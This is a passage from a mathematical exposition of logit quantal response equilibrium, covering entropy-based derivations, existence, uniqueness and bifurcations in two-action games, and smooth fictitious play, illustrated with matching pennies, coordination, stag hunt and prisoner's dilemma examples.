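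Hofbauer and Hopkins interpret the entropy term as a control cost. An even mix of two actions is easy to carry out, while playing them with probabilities 1/999 and 998/999 takes care. At β = 1 the entropy bonus is 0.693 for the even mix and 0.008 for the uneven one. The maximum value of the problem is ln(exp(βa₁) + … + exp(βaₙ))/β, which is also the average payoff, including shocks, of the player in the first derivation. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) builds on the fact that the gradient of this expression is the logit response.

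The second derivation shows that a logit equilibrium is exactly a Nash equilibrium of the modified game in which player 1 receives x·Ay + H(x)/β and player 2 receives y·Bx + H(y)/β. The players are best-responding only in this modified game.

Neither derivation proves that people choose this way, since each assumes a convenient functional form. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call both the logit form and the entropy cost somewhat arbitrary. One reason for unease is how logit treats duplicate actions. Two equally good actions are each chosen with probability 1/2, but if the first is listed twice, each of the three entries gets probability 1/3, so the first action's total probability rises to 2/3 even though the available actions are the same.

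### A cost for every kind of shock

Other shock distributions give other smooth responses, which usually have no formula. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that the second derivation still applies if the vector of shocks has a strictly positive density everywhere, even if the shocks to different actions are correlated or differ in size. The resulting choice probabilities then maximise p·a − V(p) for some function V that is strictly convex and becomes infinitely steep at the edges of the simplex.

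The proof starts from the fact that raising the payoff of action j slightly takes probability away from action i only when the two were almost tied for best. Raising the payoff of i takes probability away from j in the same cases. The two effects are equal, so the matrix of derivatives of the choice probabilities is symmetric. A smooth map with a symmetric derivative matrix is the gradient of some function W, and here W is convex. The term V(p) subtracted from the expected payoff of a mixed strategy p is then the Legendre transform of W, which is the largest value of p·a − W(a) over all payoff vectors a. For logit, W is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials from the second derivation, and V is −H(p)/β.

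Some cost functions produce responses that no distribution of shocks can reproduce. Hofbauer and Sandholm's example, for four or more actions, is the cost −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ), which Harsanyi had used in another paper of 1973 to study how many Nash equilibria games have. In a shock model, improving action 2 lowers the probability of action 1 by an amount that depends on how often the two tie for best. If action 3 improves, it is more often the best of all, so actions 1 and 2 tie for best less often and the effect of action 2 on action 1 must weaken. Under the logarithmic cost, this effect instead strengthens at the probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Cost functions therefore describe a strictly larger family of responses than random shocks do, and a theorem about all cost functions also covers all shock models.

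Shock models are very flexible unless the distribution of shocks is restricted. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey illustrate this with two actions that pay 1 and 2. The better action has no shock, while the worse one has a shock of +2 with probability 90% and −18 otherwise. The average shock is zero, yet the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time. Independent and identically distributed shocks, as in the logit model, rule out such cases because they always make better actions more likely.

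### How quickly the response changes

The size of the reaction to a change in payoffs decides most questions about uniqueness and stability. Since ln pᵢ equals βaᵢ minus the logarithm of the denominator, raising aⱼ changes ln pᵢ at the rate β(1 − pᵢ) if j = i and −βpⱼ otherwise. Multiplying by pᵢ gives the derivatives of the probabilities, which together form the matrix

β(Diag(p) − pp′).

The matrix diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and pp′ has the entry pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. With p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1, increasing the first payoff by 0.1 raises the first probability by about 0.025 and lowers the second by about 0.015 and the third by about 0.010.

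The matrix Diag(p) − pp′ is symmetric. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) lists its other main property, that v·(Diag(p) − pp′)v is never negative and is zero only if all entries of v are equal. This expression is the variance of v with weights p. So if v is a small change in payoffs, probability shifts on balance towards the actions that gained most, and stays the same only if all actions gained equally.

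With two actions, a player's mixed strategy is given by the probability p of the first action. A small increase in that action's payoff advantage raises p at the rate βp(1 − p). This rate is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals β/4, and is close to zero when the player is nearly certain to choose one action. In unequal matching pennies, the first action's advantage for player 1 is 10y − 1, so x responds to y with slope 10βx(1 − x). For player 2 the advantage is 1 − 2x, so y responds to x with slope −2βy(1 − y). The graphs of these two responses, called response curves, are smooth, while the graphs of exact best responses have right angles.

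### Existence from Brouwer's theorem

A fixed point of the map that sends (x, y) to (p(y), q(x)) satisfies x = p(y) and y = q(x), which is the definition of a logit equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists if the domain and the map meet its conditions.

The domain is the set of all pairs of mixed strategies, a subset of a space with n + m dimensions. It is nonempty because it contains the pair of uniform mixes, and convex because an average of two lists of probabilities is again a list of probabilities. It is bounded because all coordinates lie between 0 and 1. It is also closed, because it is defined by equations and inequalities that allow equality, such as x₁ ≥ 0, and is therefore compact.

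The map sends this set into itself, because exponentials are positive and dividing them by their sum makes them add up to 1. It is continuous because Ay and Bx are linear in the probabilities, the exponential function is continuous, and the denominator is never zero. So every pair of payoff matrices has at least one logit equilibrium for every finite β. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) checks the same conditions for any finite number of players.

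The logit response becomes steeper as β grows but stays continuous, so it meets the theorem's continuity condition, which exact best responses do not. In two-action games, applying the one-dimensional version of the theorem to the map from x to p(q(x)) is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists.

Every action has positive probability at a logit equilibrium, so the two pure equilibria of the coordination game are never logit equilibria at finite precision. Logit equilibria may still lie very close to them. Some games have several logit equilibria.

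### McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, named the fixed point and developed its general theory. The paper replaced best responses with quantal choice models, the statistical term for models of choice among discrete alternatives. Others had already brought noise into games. Robert Rosenthal, for example, assumed in 1989 that choice probabilities rise linearly with expected payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey allowed a general distribution of payoff shocks, with logit as the leading case, and used Brouwer's theorem to prove existence for the whole class. In their equilibrium, each player responds to the other's actual choice probabilities, including the noise, rather than to what a perfect maximiser would do.

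When the shocks are private, a quantal response equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of Harsanyi's disturbed game. In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey treated the size of the shocks as an unknown to estimate from laboratory data, rather than shrinking the shocks to justify a Nash equilibrium as Harsanyi had.

### Unequal matching pennies at precision 1

At β = 1 the logit equilibrium of unequal matching pennies solves

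x = 1/(1 + exp(1 − 10y)) and y = 1/(1 + exp(2x − 1)).

The solution has no closed formula, but trial and error finds it quickly. Each trial starts with a guess for x, computes player 2's response y, and then computes player 1's response to y. A guess of x = 0.89 gives 0.895, which is higher than the guess, and a guess of 0.90 gives 0.891, which is lower. The solution lies between these guesses, at x ≈ 0.894 and y ≈ 0.313. It is the only one, because player 1's final response falls as the guess rises and so can equal the guess only once.

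Unlike the Nash equilibrium, the logit equilibrium makes player 1's mix depend on the large payoff:

| Player 1's payoff for matching on the first action | Nash equilibrium (x, y) | Logit equilibrium at β = 1 (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.722, 0.391) |
| 9 | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.894, 0.313) |

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proved that this own-payoff effect does not depend on the logit formula. Their game has slightly different payoffs, but the argument carries over. Suppose the large payoff rises and y does not fall. Player 1's first action becomes more attractive, so x rises, and player 2, who wants to avoid a match, must lower y. This contradicts the assumption, so y must fall. Since y depends only on x and falls only when x rises, x must rise too. The argument requires responses to be continuous and an action's probability to rise with its payoff.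 If better actions are also always more likely, the equilibrium must have x between 0.5 and 1 and y between 0.1 and 0.5, which is a fifth of all possible pairs. Laboratory players also show the own-payoff effect.

### What a player loses

A player at a logit equilibrium could do better by switching to the best action, and the entropy derivation gives a limit to the gain. The strategy x maximises x·Ay + H(x)/β. Always playing the best action is one of the alternatives, and its entropy is zero, so

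x·Ay + H(x)/β ≥ the largest entry of Ay.

Player 1's loss is therefore at most H(x)/β, which is at most ln(n)/β because entropy never exceeds ln(n). For player 2 the bound is ln(m)/β. With ten actions, the bound is 2.3 payoff units at β = 1 and 0.023 at β = 100. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, so every logit equilibrium is one, with ε equal to the larger of the two bounds. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) gives the exact loss, which depends on the equilibrium strategies. For player 1 it is (H(x) + ln(xₘₐₓ))/β, where xₘₐₓ is the largest probability in x. With two actions, this loss never exceeds about 0.28/β, while the bound ln(2)/β is about 0.69/β.

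A bound on the players' losses does not limit how far their strategies are from a Nash equilibrium. In unequal matching pennies at β = 1, player 1 loses only 0.23 and player 2 only 0.25 by not playing a best response to the other's strategy, yet their strategies are far from the Nash equilibrium. Both earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, with player 1 averaging 2.59 a round instead of 0.9 and player 2 averaging 0.65 instead of 0.5. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey cite a more extreme case, the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a claim, both receive the lower one, and a transfer rewards whoever named it. For some payoffs the Nash equilibrium is the lowest possible claim, while almost all the probability in the logit equilibrium is on the highest claims.

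### From β = 0 to a Nash equilibrium

Raising β closes the gap in the end, though not steadily. These are the logit equilibria of unequal matching pennies:

| β | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.100 |

As β increases, player 1's probability moves away from its Nash value of 0.5 and then returns. For large β it is still about ln(9)/(2β) away, because player 2 plays the two actions in a ratio close to 1 to 9, which requires a payoff difference of ln(9)/β.

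McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if logit equilibria converge as β grows without limit, they converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Suppose that in the limit some action's payoff is δ below that of the best action. Payoffs are continuous, so for all large β the gap is at least δ/2, and the action's odds against the best one are at most exp(−βδ/2), which tends to zero. Any action with positive probability in the limit must therefore be a best response.

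Not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit. In Nash's example of instability, players get a positive payoff only if both choose the first action, so that action's payoff is never lower than the second's. Each player therefore chooses the first action with probability at least 0.5 at every β, and the logit equilibria converge to both players choosing it. The other Nash equilibrium, in which both choose the second action, is close to logit equilibria of slightly different games. If the players also get 0.1 when both choose the second action, then at β = 100 there is a logit equilibrium in which each plays it more than 99.99% of the time. Solan and Solan (2019) proved the general result in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*. For large β, every pair of a game and one of its Nash equilibria is close to a pair of a game of the same size and one of its logit equilibria,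 and the same bound on the distance applies to all games of that size.

McKelvey and Palfrey also used the limit to choose among Nash equilibria. At β = 0, the only logit equilibrium is for everyone to play the uniform mix. As β increases, the equilibrium traces a curve, the principal branch, which in almost all games leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, calls this the limiting logit equilibrium and describes the usual motivation, that players with more experience estimate their payoffs more precisely. This motivation is loose, because the branch is a curve of equilibria and its construction does not show that learning players would follow it.

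Any other logit equilibria lie on separate curves. According to Bland and Turocy, each of these curves joins two Nash equilibria and so has to turn back at some finite β. The principal branch can also turn back, so that β falls for a while. Programs therefore move along the length of the curve and let β adjust. Gambit, a software package for computing equilibria, traces the branch this way until no player could gain more than a small fraction of the range of payoffs by deviating. The exceptional games include the coordination game, where the branch forks. The game's symmetry makes (0.5, 0.5) a logit equilibrium at every β, and going straight on at the fork leads to the mixed equilibrium. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) studies how such forks break up when the game changes slightly.

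A standard criterion for selecting an equilibrium in two-action coordination games is risk dominance, from Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the pure equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Theodore Turocy argued in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) that the principal branch converges to this equilibrium whenever the responses satisfy a monotonicity property. Zhang and Hofbauer showed in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016) that it does not always do so.

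A small game confirms their point. Both players get 1 if both choose the first action. If both choose the second, player 1 gets 0.1 and player 2 gets 5. If their actions differ, both get 0. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for the first equilibrium and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so the first is risk-dominant. The branch starts at (0.5, 0.5) and passes through about (0.51, 0.13) at β = 1. Player 2 has much more at stake and so shifts to the second action at low precision, while player 1 is still close to an even mix. Player 1's second action is then slightly better, and x, the probability that player 1 chooses the first action, falls to 0.27 at β = 10 and 0.007 at β = 50, so the branch ends at the second equilibrium. The selection depends on the relative size of the two players' payoffs, because a common β makes the player with larger payoffs more precise. Dividing player 2's payoffs by 50 would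 change the selected equilibrium but not the exact best responses.

The method is still used. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) follows the principal branch to fit logit equilibria to observed play. It includes the Nash equilibrium at β = ∞ as a candidate only if a numerical check shows that the branch converges to it. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) changes the logit equations so that the path can start from any fully mixed strategies and ends at a perfect equilibrium, one that survives small mistakes by the opponents.

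## Uniqueness in two-action games: when the response curves cross once

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one logit equilibrium but does not limit how many there can be. When each player has two actions, a single number describes each player's strategy, so ordinary calculus is enough to count the equilibria.

Let x and y again be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play their first actions. Player 1's gain from the first action, meaning its expected payoff minus that of the second action, is linear in y, and we write it as ay + b. Player 2's gain is cx + d. Player 1's gain is therefore b when player 2 plays the second action for certain, and a + b when player 2 plays the first for certain.

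| Game | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain | ac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 4y − 2 | 2 − 4x | −16 |
| Unequal matching pennies | 10y − 1 | 1 − 2x | −20 |
| Coordination game | 2y − 1 | 2x − 1 | 4 |

Writing L(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a logit equilibrium is a solution of

x = L(β(ay + b)) and y = L(β(cx + d)).

Since the derivative of L is L(1 − L), x responds to y at the rate βa·x(1 − x), and y responds to x at the rate βc·y(1 − y). Logit probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are positive. Player 1's response curve therefore rises everywhere if a is positive and falls everywhere if a is negative. The same is true of player 2's curve and c.

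### Opposite signs: one equilibrium at every precision

In matching pennies, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, so a is positive and c is negative. Let F(x) be player 1's response to player 2's response to x. If x rises, player 2's response y falls, and player 1's response to the lower y falls too. F is therefore strictly decreasing, and so is F(x) − x. This difference is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, because F lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is also continuous, so it equals zero exactly once. That x and player 2's response to it form the only logit equilibrium. The argument is the same if a is negative and c is positive. If either is zero, F is constant and has one fixed point.

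The proof assumes only that each player's response is continuous, puts positive probability on both actions, and increases in the player's own gain, so it also covers smooth responses other than logit and players with different precisions. The result holds at every finite β, including values large enough that both curves are close to exact best responses.

Players may be unable to find an equilibrium by reasoning alone, even when it is unique. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, study players who know the distribution of the payoff shocks and know that everyone maximises, but do not know the equilibrium. One of their examples is unequal matching pennies at β = 5, where the only equilibrium is about (0.702, 0.117). Player 2's gain, 1 − 2x, always lies between −1 and 1, so player 1 can infer that y lies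 between 0.007 and 0.993. From this, player 2 can infer only that x is between 0.009 and almost 1, and further rounds of this reasoning barely narrow the ranges. When a and c have the same sign, the same reasoning leads to the lowest and highest equilibria, and so to the exact equilibrium if there is only one, but these games can have several.

### Same sign: the slope product

Two monotone response curves can cross only once if one rises and the other falls. If both rise or both fall, their composition F is increasing and can have several fixed points. For example, the map that sends p to p² is increasing on the interval from 0 to 1 and has fixed points at 0 and 1.

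The two cases in which a and c have the same sign are equivalent. Swapping the labels of player 2's actions replaces y with 1 − y and reverses the signs of both a and c, which turns two falling curves into two rising ones and leaves the product ac unchanged.

What matters is the slope of F at an equilibrium, which is the product of the two response rates:

S = β²ac · x(1 − x) · y(1 − y).

F is above the diagonal at x = 0 and below it at x = 1. At any crossing where S is below 1, F passes from above the diagonal to below it. Between two such crossings, F would have to cross back above the diagonal, and S would be at least 1 there. So if S is below 1 at every equilibrium, there is only one equilibrium.

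A cruder version of this condition can be checked without knowing the equilibria. Neither x(1 − x) nor y(1 − y) exceeds 1/4, so S is at most β²ac/16. The equilibrium is therefore unique whenever β²ac < 16, or equivalently when the precision β is below 4/√(ac). It is also unique when β²ac = 16, because F then has slope 1 at no more than one point.

The bound is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Liu and Maccheroni's other main example is a vaccination game between two populations, with gains 4 − 5y and 12 − 13x from staying unvaccinated. The game has three Nash equilibria. The bound guarantees a unique logit equilibrium up to β = 0.496. They use β = 0.5, just beyond the bound, and the game still has only one logit equilibrium, at about (0.396, 0.968), where S is only 0.12.

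However large β is, there are never more than three logit equilibria. To see this, substitute player 2's response y = L(β(cx + d)) into player 1's equation. The equilibria are then the zeros of

G(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − β(ay + b),

whose slope is (1 − S)/(x(1 − x)), with S now evaluated along player 2's whole response curve. The logarithms of x(1 − x) and of y(1 − y) are both concave in x, so S rises to a single peak and then falls. It can equal 1 at most twice. G therefore changes direction at most twice and has at most three zeros.

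### The coordination game splits at β = 2

In the coordination game, the bound 4/√(ac) is exactly 2. Every equilibrium has x = y, because if x were larger than y, player 2 would face the larger gain and y would have to be larger than x. Writing m = 2x − 1 for the difference between the probabilities of the two actions, the equilibrium condition becomes

m = tanh(βm/2).

The hyperbolic tangent is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. If β is at most 2, the right-hand side is closer to zero than m for every nonzero m, so the only equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5). If β is above 2, the right-hand side starts out steeper than the diagonal and then flattens, so it also meets the diagonal at one positive m and at the corresponding negative m.

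| β | Logit equilibria (x = y) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 0.315, 0.5, 0.685 |
| 2.5 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 |
| 3 | 0.071, 0.5, 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 |

Just above the threshold, the outer equilibria move away from the centre quickly. Raising the precision β by 5%, from 2 to 2.1, puts them nearly 0.2 from it. This splitting of one equilibrium into three at a single point is called a pitchfork bifurcation. The slope product at (0.5, 0.5) is β²/4, which exceeds 1 when β > 2, and this affects whether learning can settle there.

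The threshold depends on the scale of the payoffs. Nash's harsher version, with −10 for a mismatch, has gains 11 times as large, so its threshold is 2/11, about 0.18. In *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, Tongxi Wang (2026) derives the same equation, m = tanh(βm/2), from a one-population model and uses it to show that the constant in a uniqueness bound for any number of actions cannot be improved.

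In most coordination games, the new equilibria appear away from the original one. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt a stag get 6 each and two who both hunt hares get 2 each. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The gain from hunting the stag is 5y − 2 for player 1 and 5x − 2 for player 2. The bound guarantees a unique equilibrium up to β = 0.8, but the equilibrium remains unique up to about 1.38. By then it has moved from (0.5, 0.5) at β = 0 to (0.98, 0.98), and two new equilibria appear together near (0.18, 0.18). As β increases further, one of the new equilibria approaches (0, 0), where both players hunt hares, and the other approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium at (0.4, 0.4). A change in which two equilibria appear or vanish together is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation.

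Changes in noise can therefore have lasting effects. Suppose two players are at the hare equilibrium at β = 3 and their precision falls below 1.38. That equilibrium disappears, and the only one left lies on the stag side. If their play moves there and their precision then recovers, they stay on the stag side. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) simulates this kind of path and finds that, in some coordination games, the outcome depends on when and how strongly each player's noise changes. In the stag hunt, the surviving equilibrium is the one near the risk-dominant equilibrium, though Zhang and Hofbauer showed that the principal branch does not always lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

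If players gain by choosing different actions, the number of equilibria depends on whether they have separate roles. With gains of 1 − 2y and 1 − 2x, the game is the coordination game with player 2's actions renamed, and at β = 3 it has three equilibria: (0.5, 0.5), (0.929, 0.071) and (0.071, 0.929). Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, consider a single population whose members meet each other, which forces x and y to be equal. Only (0.5, 0.5) is then an equilibrium, because the right-hand side of x = L(β(1 − 2x)) falls as x rises, so the two sides are equal only once. They prove that a two-action population game has one logit equilibrium at every precision unless it is a coordination game. They also give an equation for the precision at which a coordination game goes from one equilibrium to three, which yields 1.38 for the stag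 hunt.

Separate roles matter in the battle of the sexes, a game that the primer by Goeree and colleagues takes from an experiment. Two players who choose the same action get nothing. If they differ, the one who holds out for the preferred action gets 6 and the one who yields gets 2. The gain from yielding is 2 − 8y, where y is the probability that the other player yields. At the primer's precision of β = 0.4, the only logit equilibrium has both players yielding about 39% of the time. Above about 0.53 there are two more, in which one player yields more often than the other. In the experiment people yielded 37% of the time, and matching that exactly requires β of about 0.55, slightly above that threshold. The primer considers only equilibria in which both players behave alike, which is reasonable because the experiment paired people at random and did not let them communicate.

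### One Nash equilibrium, three logit equilibria

The games above with several logit equilibria also have several Nash equilibria, which suggests that a unique Nash equilibrium might guarantee a unique logit equilibrium. It does not. Consider the gains 10y + 0.5 for player 1 and 20x − 18 for player 2. One set of payoffs that produces them is this:

| Actions of player 1 and player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
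|---|---|---|
| first, first | 10.5 | 2 |
| first, second | 0.5 | 0 |
| second, first | 0 | −18 |
| second, second | 0 | 0 |

Player 1's gain from the first action is positive whatever player 2 does, so that action is dominant. Player 2's best response is also the first action, since player 2's gain from it is then 20 − 18 = 2. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (1, 1).

At β = 1, six evaluations of F locate three logit equilibria:

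| x | F(x) | Sign of F(x) − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.633 | positive |
| 0.64 | 0.635 | negative |
| 0.77 | 0.767 | negative |
| 0.78 | 0.791 | positive |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | positive |
| 1 | 0.9999 | negative |

F is continuous, so it has a fixed point wherever the sign changes. Narrowing the intervals gives the following solutions.

| x | y | Slope product S | Average payoffs of players 1 and 2 |
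|---|---|---|---|
| 0.634 | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.35, −0.03 |
| 0.772 | 0.072 | 2.35 | 0.94, −0.18 |
| 0.9999 | 0.881 | 0.002 | 9.31, 1.76 |

The equilibrium at x = 0.634 exists because player 1's dominant action is only slightly better when player 2 avoids the first action. At β = 1, a gain of 0.5 makes player 1 choose the dominant action just 62% of the time. Player 2 would need x to be above 0.9 to risk losing 18 on the first action, so player 2 stays with the second. This keeps player 1's gain small and x below 0.9, although both players would be much better off near (1, 1).

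The three equilibria exist together for β between about 0.49 and 2.41. The principal branch starts at (0.5, 0.5) when β = 0 and has reached x = 0.97 when the other two equilibria appear as a pair near x = 0.685. The pair merges again near x = 0.79 and vanishes at β = 2.41. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria can converge only to Nash equilibria as the noise disappears, so the pair has to vanish at some point. The pair forms a closed loop that never touches the principal branch, so a program that traces the branch from β = 0 will not find it.

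### Kianercy and Galstyan's classification

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) determines which two-action games can have several logit equilibria. It studies a learning rule in which players keep running estimates of each action's payoff and choose between actions by softmax. The logit equilibria are the rule's rest points with both players' probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Each player has a separate noise level T, the inverse of the precision.

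If ac is negative, they find one equilibrium, by an argument like the one above. If ac is positive, the actions can be named so that a and c are both positive, and the classification depends on y* = −b/a, where player 1 is indifferent, and x* = −d/c, where player 2 is indifferent. A player whose indifference point lies outside the range from 0 to 1 has a dominant action.

| y* | x* | Nash equilibria | Logit equilibria |
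|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | three | one at low precision, three at high precision |
| below 0 | below 1/2 | one | one at every precision |
| below 0 | between 1/2 and 1 | one | three for some pairs of precisions |
| below 0 | above 1 | one | three for some pairs of precisions, in part of this range |

Swapping the players, or renaming both players' actions, gives the remaining cases. Uniqueness in the second row follows from concavity. If player 1's first action is dominant, x is above 1/2 at any equilibrium. Player 2's gain is then positive, so both responses lie on the upper half of the logit curve, where it is concave. F is therefore increasing and concave, and it lies above the diagonal at x = 1/2 and below it at x = 1, so it crosses the diagonal once. In the third row, player 2 prefers the first action only if player 1 is likely enough to play the first action,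 and noise in player 1's choices may make that probability too low.

The example with gains 10y + 0.5 and 20x − 18 belongs to the third row, with y* = −0.05 and x* = 0.9. Its extra equilibria depend on player 1's noise rather than player 2's. Suppose player 2 best-responds exactly, and let β₁ be player 1's precision. Player 1 then plays the first action with probability L(0.5β₁) when player 2 plays the second action and L(10.5β₁) when player 2 plays the first. Both cases are equilibria if the first probability is below 0.9 and the second above it, which holds for β₁ between 0.21 and 4.39.

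Kianercy and Galstyan also state that when both players have the same noise level, a game with one Nash equilibrium has only one rest point. The example contradicts this, since it has three rest points with β = 1 for both players. The statement also conflicts with their own results for unequal noise. A player's logit response depends on payoffs and noise level only through their ratio. Multiplying player 2's payoffs and noise level by the same positive constant therefore changes neither the responses nor the Nash equilibria, and the constant can be chosen to make the two players' noise levels equal. Any game with three rest points at unequal noise levels thus has an equivalent game with three rest points at equal noise levels.

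The mistake is in a footnote, which derives a quadratic equation, AT² + BT + C = 0, for the common noise level at which two equilibria merge. The footnote requires A and C to have opposite signs for a positive solution to exist, but if both are positive, the equation can have two positive solutions. In the example, at x = 0.791, these are T = 0.415 and T = 2.64, and the smaller one corresponds to β = 2.41, where the pair of equilibria vanishes. The classification still holds when the two players' noise levels can differ, but equal noise does not rule out extra equilibria. If a game has one Nash equilibrium, its logit equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique at every precision if ac is zero or negative, or if the game belongs to the second row of the table or one of its mirror images.

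### Extra equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma

*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* finds the same phenomenon in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The paper treats the logit equilibria of all two-action games as points on one surface, and proves that the surface has only two kinds of singularity, folds and cusps. A cusp is a point where two folds meet and three equilibria merge into one. In some games with a single Nash equilibrium, the paper finds a "pleated loop", in which one logit equilibrium splits into three at a pitchfork bifurcation as precision rises, and the three merge back into one at a second pitchfork as precision rises further.

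The following prisoner's dilemma has such a loop even though the players have identical payoffs and precisions. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 0.05 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4.05 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating therefore loses 1.05 against a cooperator but only 0.05 against a defector. If players 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities x and y, their gains from cooperating are −(0.05 + y) and −(0.05 + x). Defection is dominant, but at β = 20 there are three logit equilibria (x, y), at about (0.075, 0.075), (0.261, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.261). In the last two, one player cooperates about a quarter of the time because cooperating loses little against a near-certain defector, and the other almost never cooperates because it loses more against someone who sometimes does.

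The equilibrium with equal probabilities splits where its slope product reaches 1, which happens at β of about 7 and again at about 61. Between those values there are three equilibria, and outside them one. For a game with the same gains for both players, let s be the common probability of cooperating and ω = −b/a the indifference probability. Setting S = 1 gives

ω = s − s(1 − s) ln((1 − s)/s).

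If ω is negative, as in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, the equation has a solution only if ω is at least about −0.0998, the lowest value of the right-hand side. This agrees with *Mathematica code for the topological analysis of Thom's Catastrophes* (Harré, Harris and McCallum, 2024), which locates the closed loops at indifference probabilities between −0.1 and 0 or between 1 and 1.1. The example has ω = −0.05, which is in the first of these ranges.

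Ordinary laboratory prisoner's dilemmas are far from this range. In the one that Andreoni and Miller ran in 1993, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 4 against a defector and by 5 against a cooperator, so ω is −4 and there is one logit equilibrium at every precision. The extra equilibria exist only if the loss from cooperating is less than about a tenth as large against a defector as against a cooperator. Even then, Gavin and colleagues' one-population model has only the equilibrium in which both players cooperate with the same probability, because the other two require players in distinct roles.

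## Smooth fictitious play and the eigenvalue test in two-action games, 1993 to 1999

Three papers from the 1990s showed that in two-action games, if players make logit responses to the frequencies of each other's past actions, play converges to a logit equilibrium with probability 1. They also showed that the eigenvalues of a two-by-two Jacobian identify the equilibria to which play can converge.

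### Fudenberg and Kreps's model

In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, the working paper behind their 1993 article, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) argued that for players to have learned a mixed equilibrium, the probabilities with which they intend to choose each action should converge, not just the frequencies of those actions.

This is hard to achieve with exact best responses. Fudenberg and Kreps constructed learning rules that converge in the stronger sense to any given Nash equilibrium, but the rules assume the result. In one of them, players believe that the opponent is using the equilibrium mix until the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. That belief leaves them indifferent between their own actions, and they then happen to choose exactly the equilibrium mix.

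Harsanyi's private payoff shocks remove the need for such luck. In every round, each player calculates the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, sees a fresh shock to their own payoffs, and picks the action with the highest total of expected payoff and shock. The shocks are independent across rounds and players, and nobody sees the opponent's. If the shocks have the extreme-value distribution that produces logit choice, player 1 plays their first action with probability p(y) and player 2 plays theirs with probability q(x), where x and y are the frequencies with which players 1 and 2 have played their first actions so far. Players don't need to know the opponent's payoffs or the equilibrium. They may start with initial beliefs, which count as a few imaginary rounds and matter less as real rounds accumulate.

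Suppose that after ten rounds of unequal matching pennies at β = 1, player 1 has used the first action eight times and player 2 has used it three times. Player 1's gain from the first action is 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, so player 1 chooses it with probability 0.881. Player 2's gain is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so player 2 chooses it with probability 0.354. After round 11, x will be either 9/11 or 8/11, with expected value 0.807, slightly above the current 0.8. y will be either 4/11 or 3/11, with expected value 0.305.

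In this model the same two people meet in every round, yet neither considers how their current move will affect the other's future play. Fudenberg and Kreps themselves called this "a fairly unsavory combination". Ignoring that effect is easier to accept if x and y describe two large populations whose members meet at random, since one person's move then hardly affects what future opponents do.

### From rounds to a differential equation

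As in exact fictitious play, round t + 1 moves a player's frequency by 1/(t + 1) of the distance to the latest move (1 for the first action, 0 for the second). The expected value of player 1's move is now p(y). The expected changes in round t + 1 are therefore

(p(y) − x)/(t + 1) for player 1 and (q(x) − y)/(t + 1) for player 2.

The factor 1/(t + 1) slows both players equally, so it affects how fast they travel and leaves their direction alone. A clock that advances by 1/(t + 1) in round t + 1 absorbs it. Per unit of this clock's time, the expected motion is

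x' = p(y) − x, y' = q(x) − y.

These are the smooth best-response dynamics. After t rounds, clock time is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or about ln t + 0.577, so the number of rounds grows by a factor of about 2.72 for each unit of clock time. Going from round 10 to round 100 takes about 2.3 units, as does going from round 100 to round 1,000. The rest points of the equations are the logit equilibria, the pairs with x = p(y) and y = q(x).

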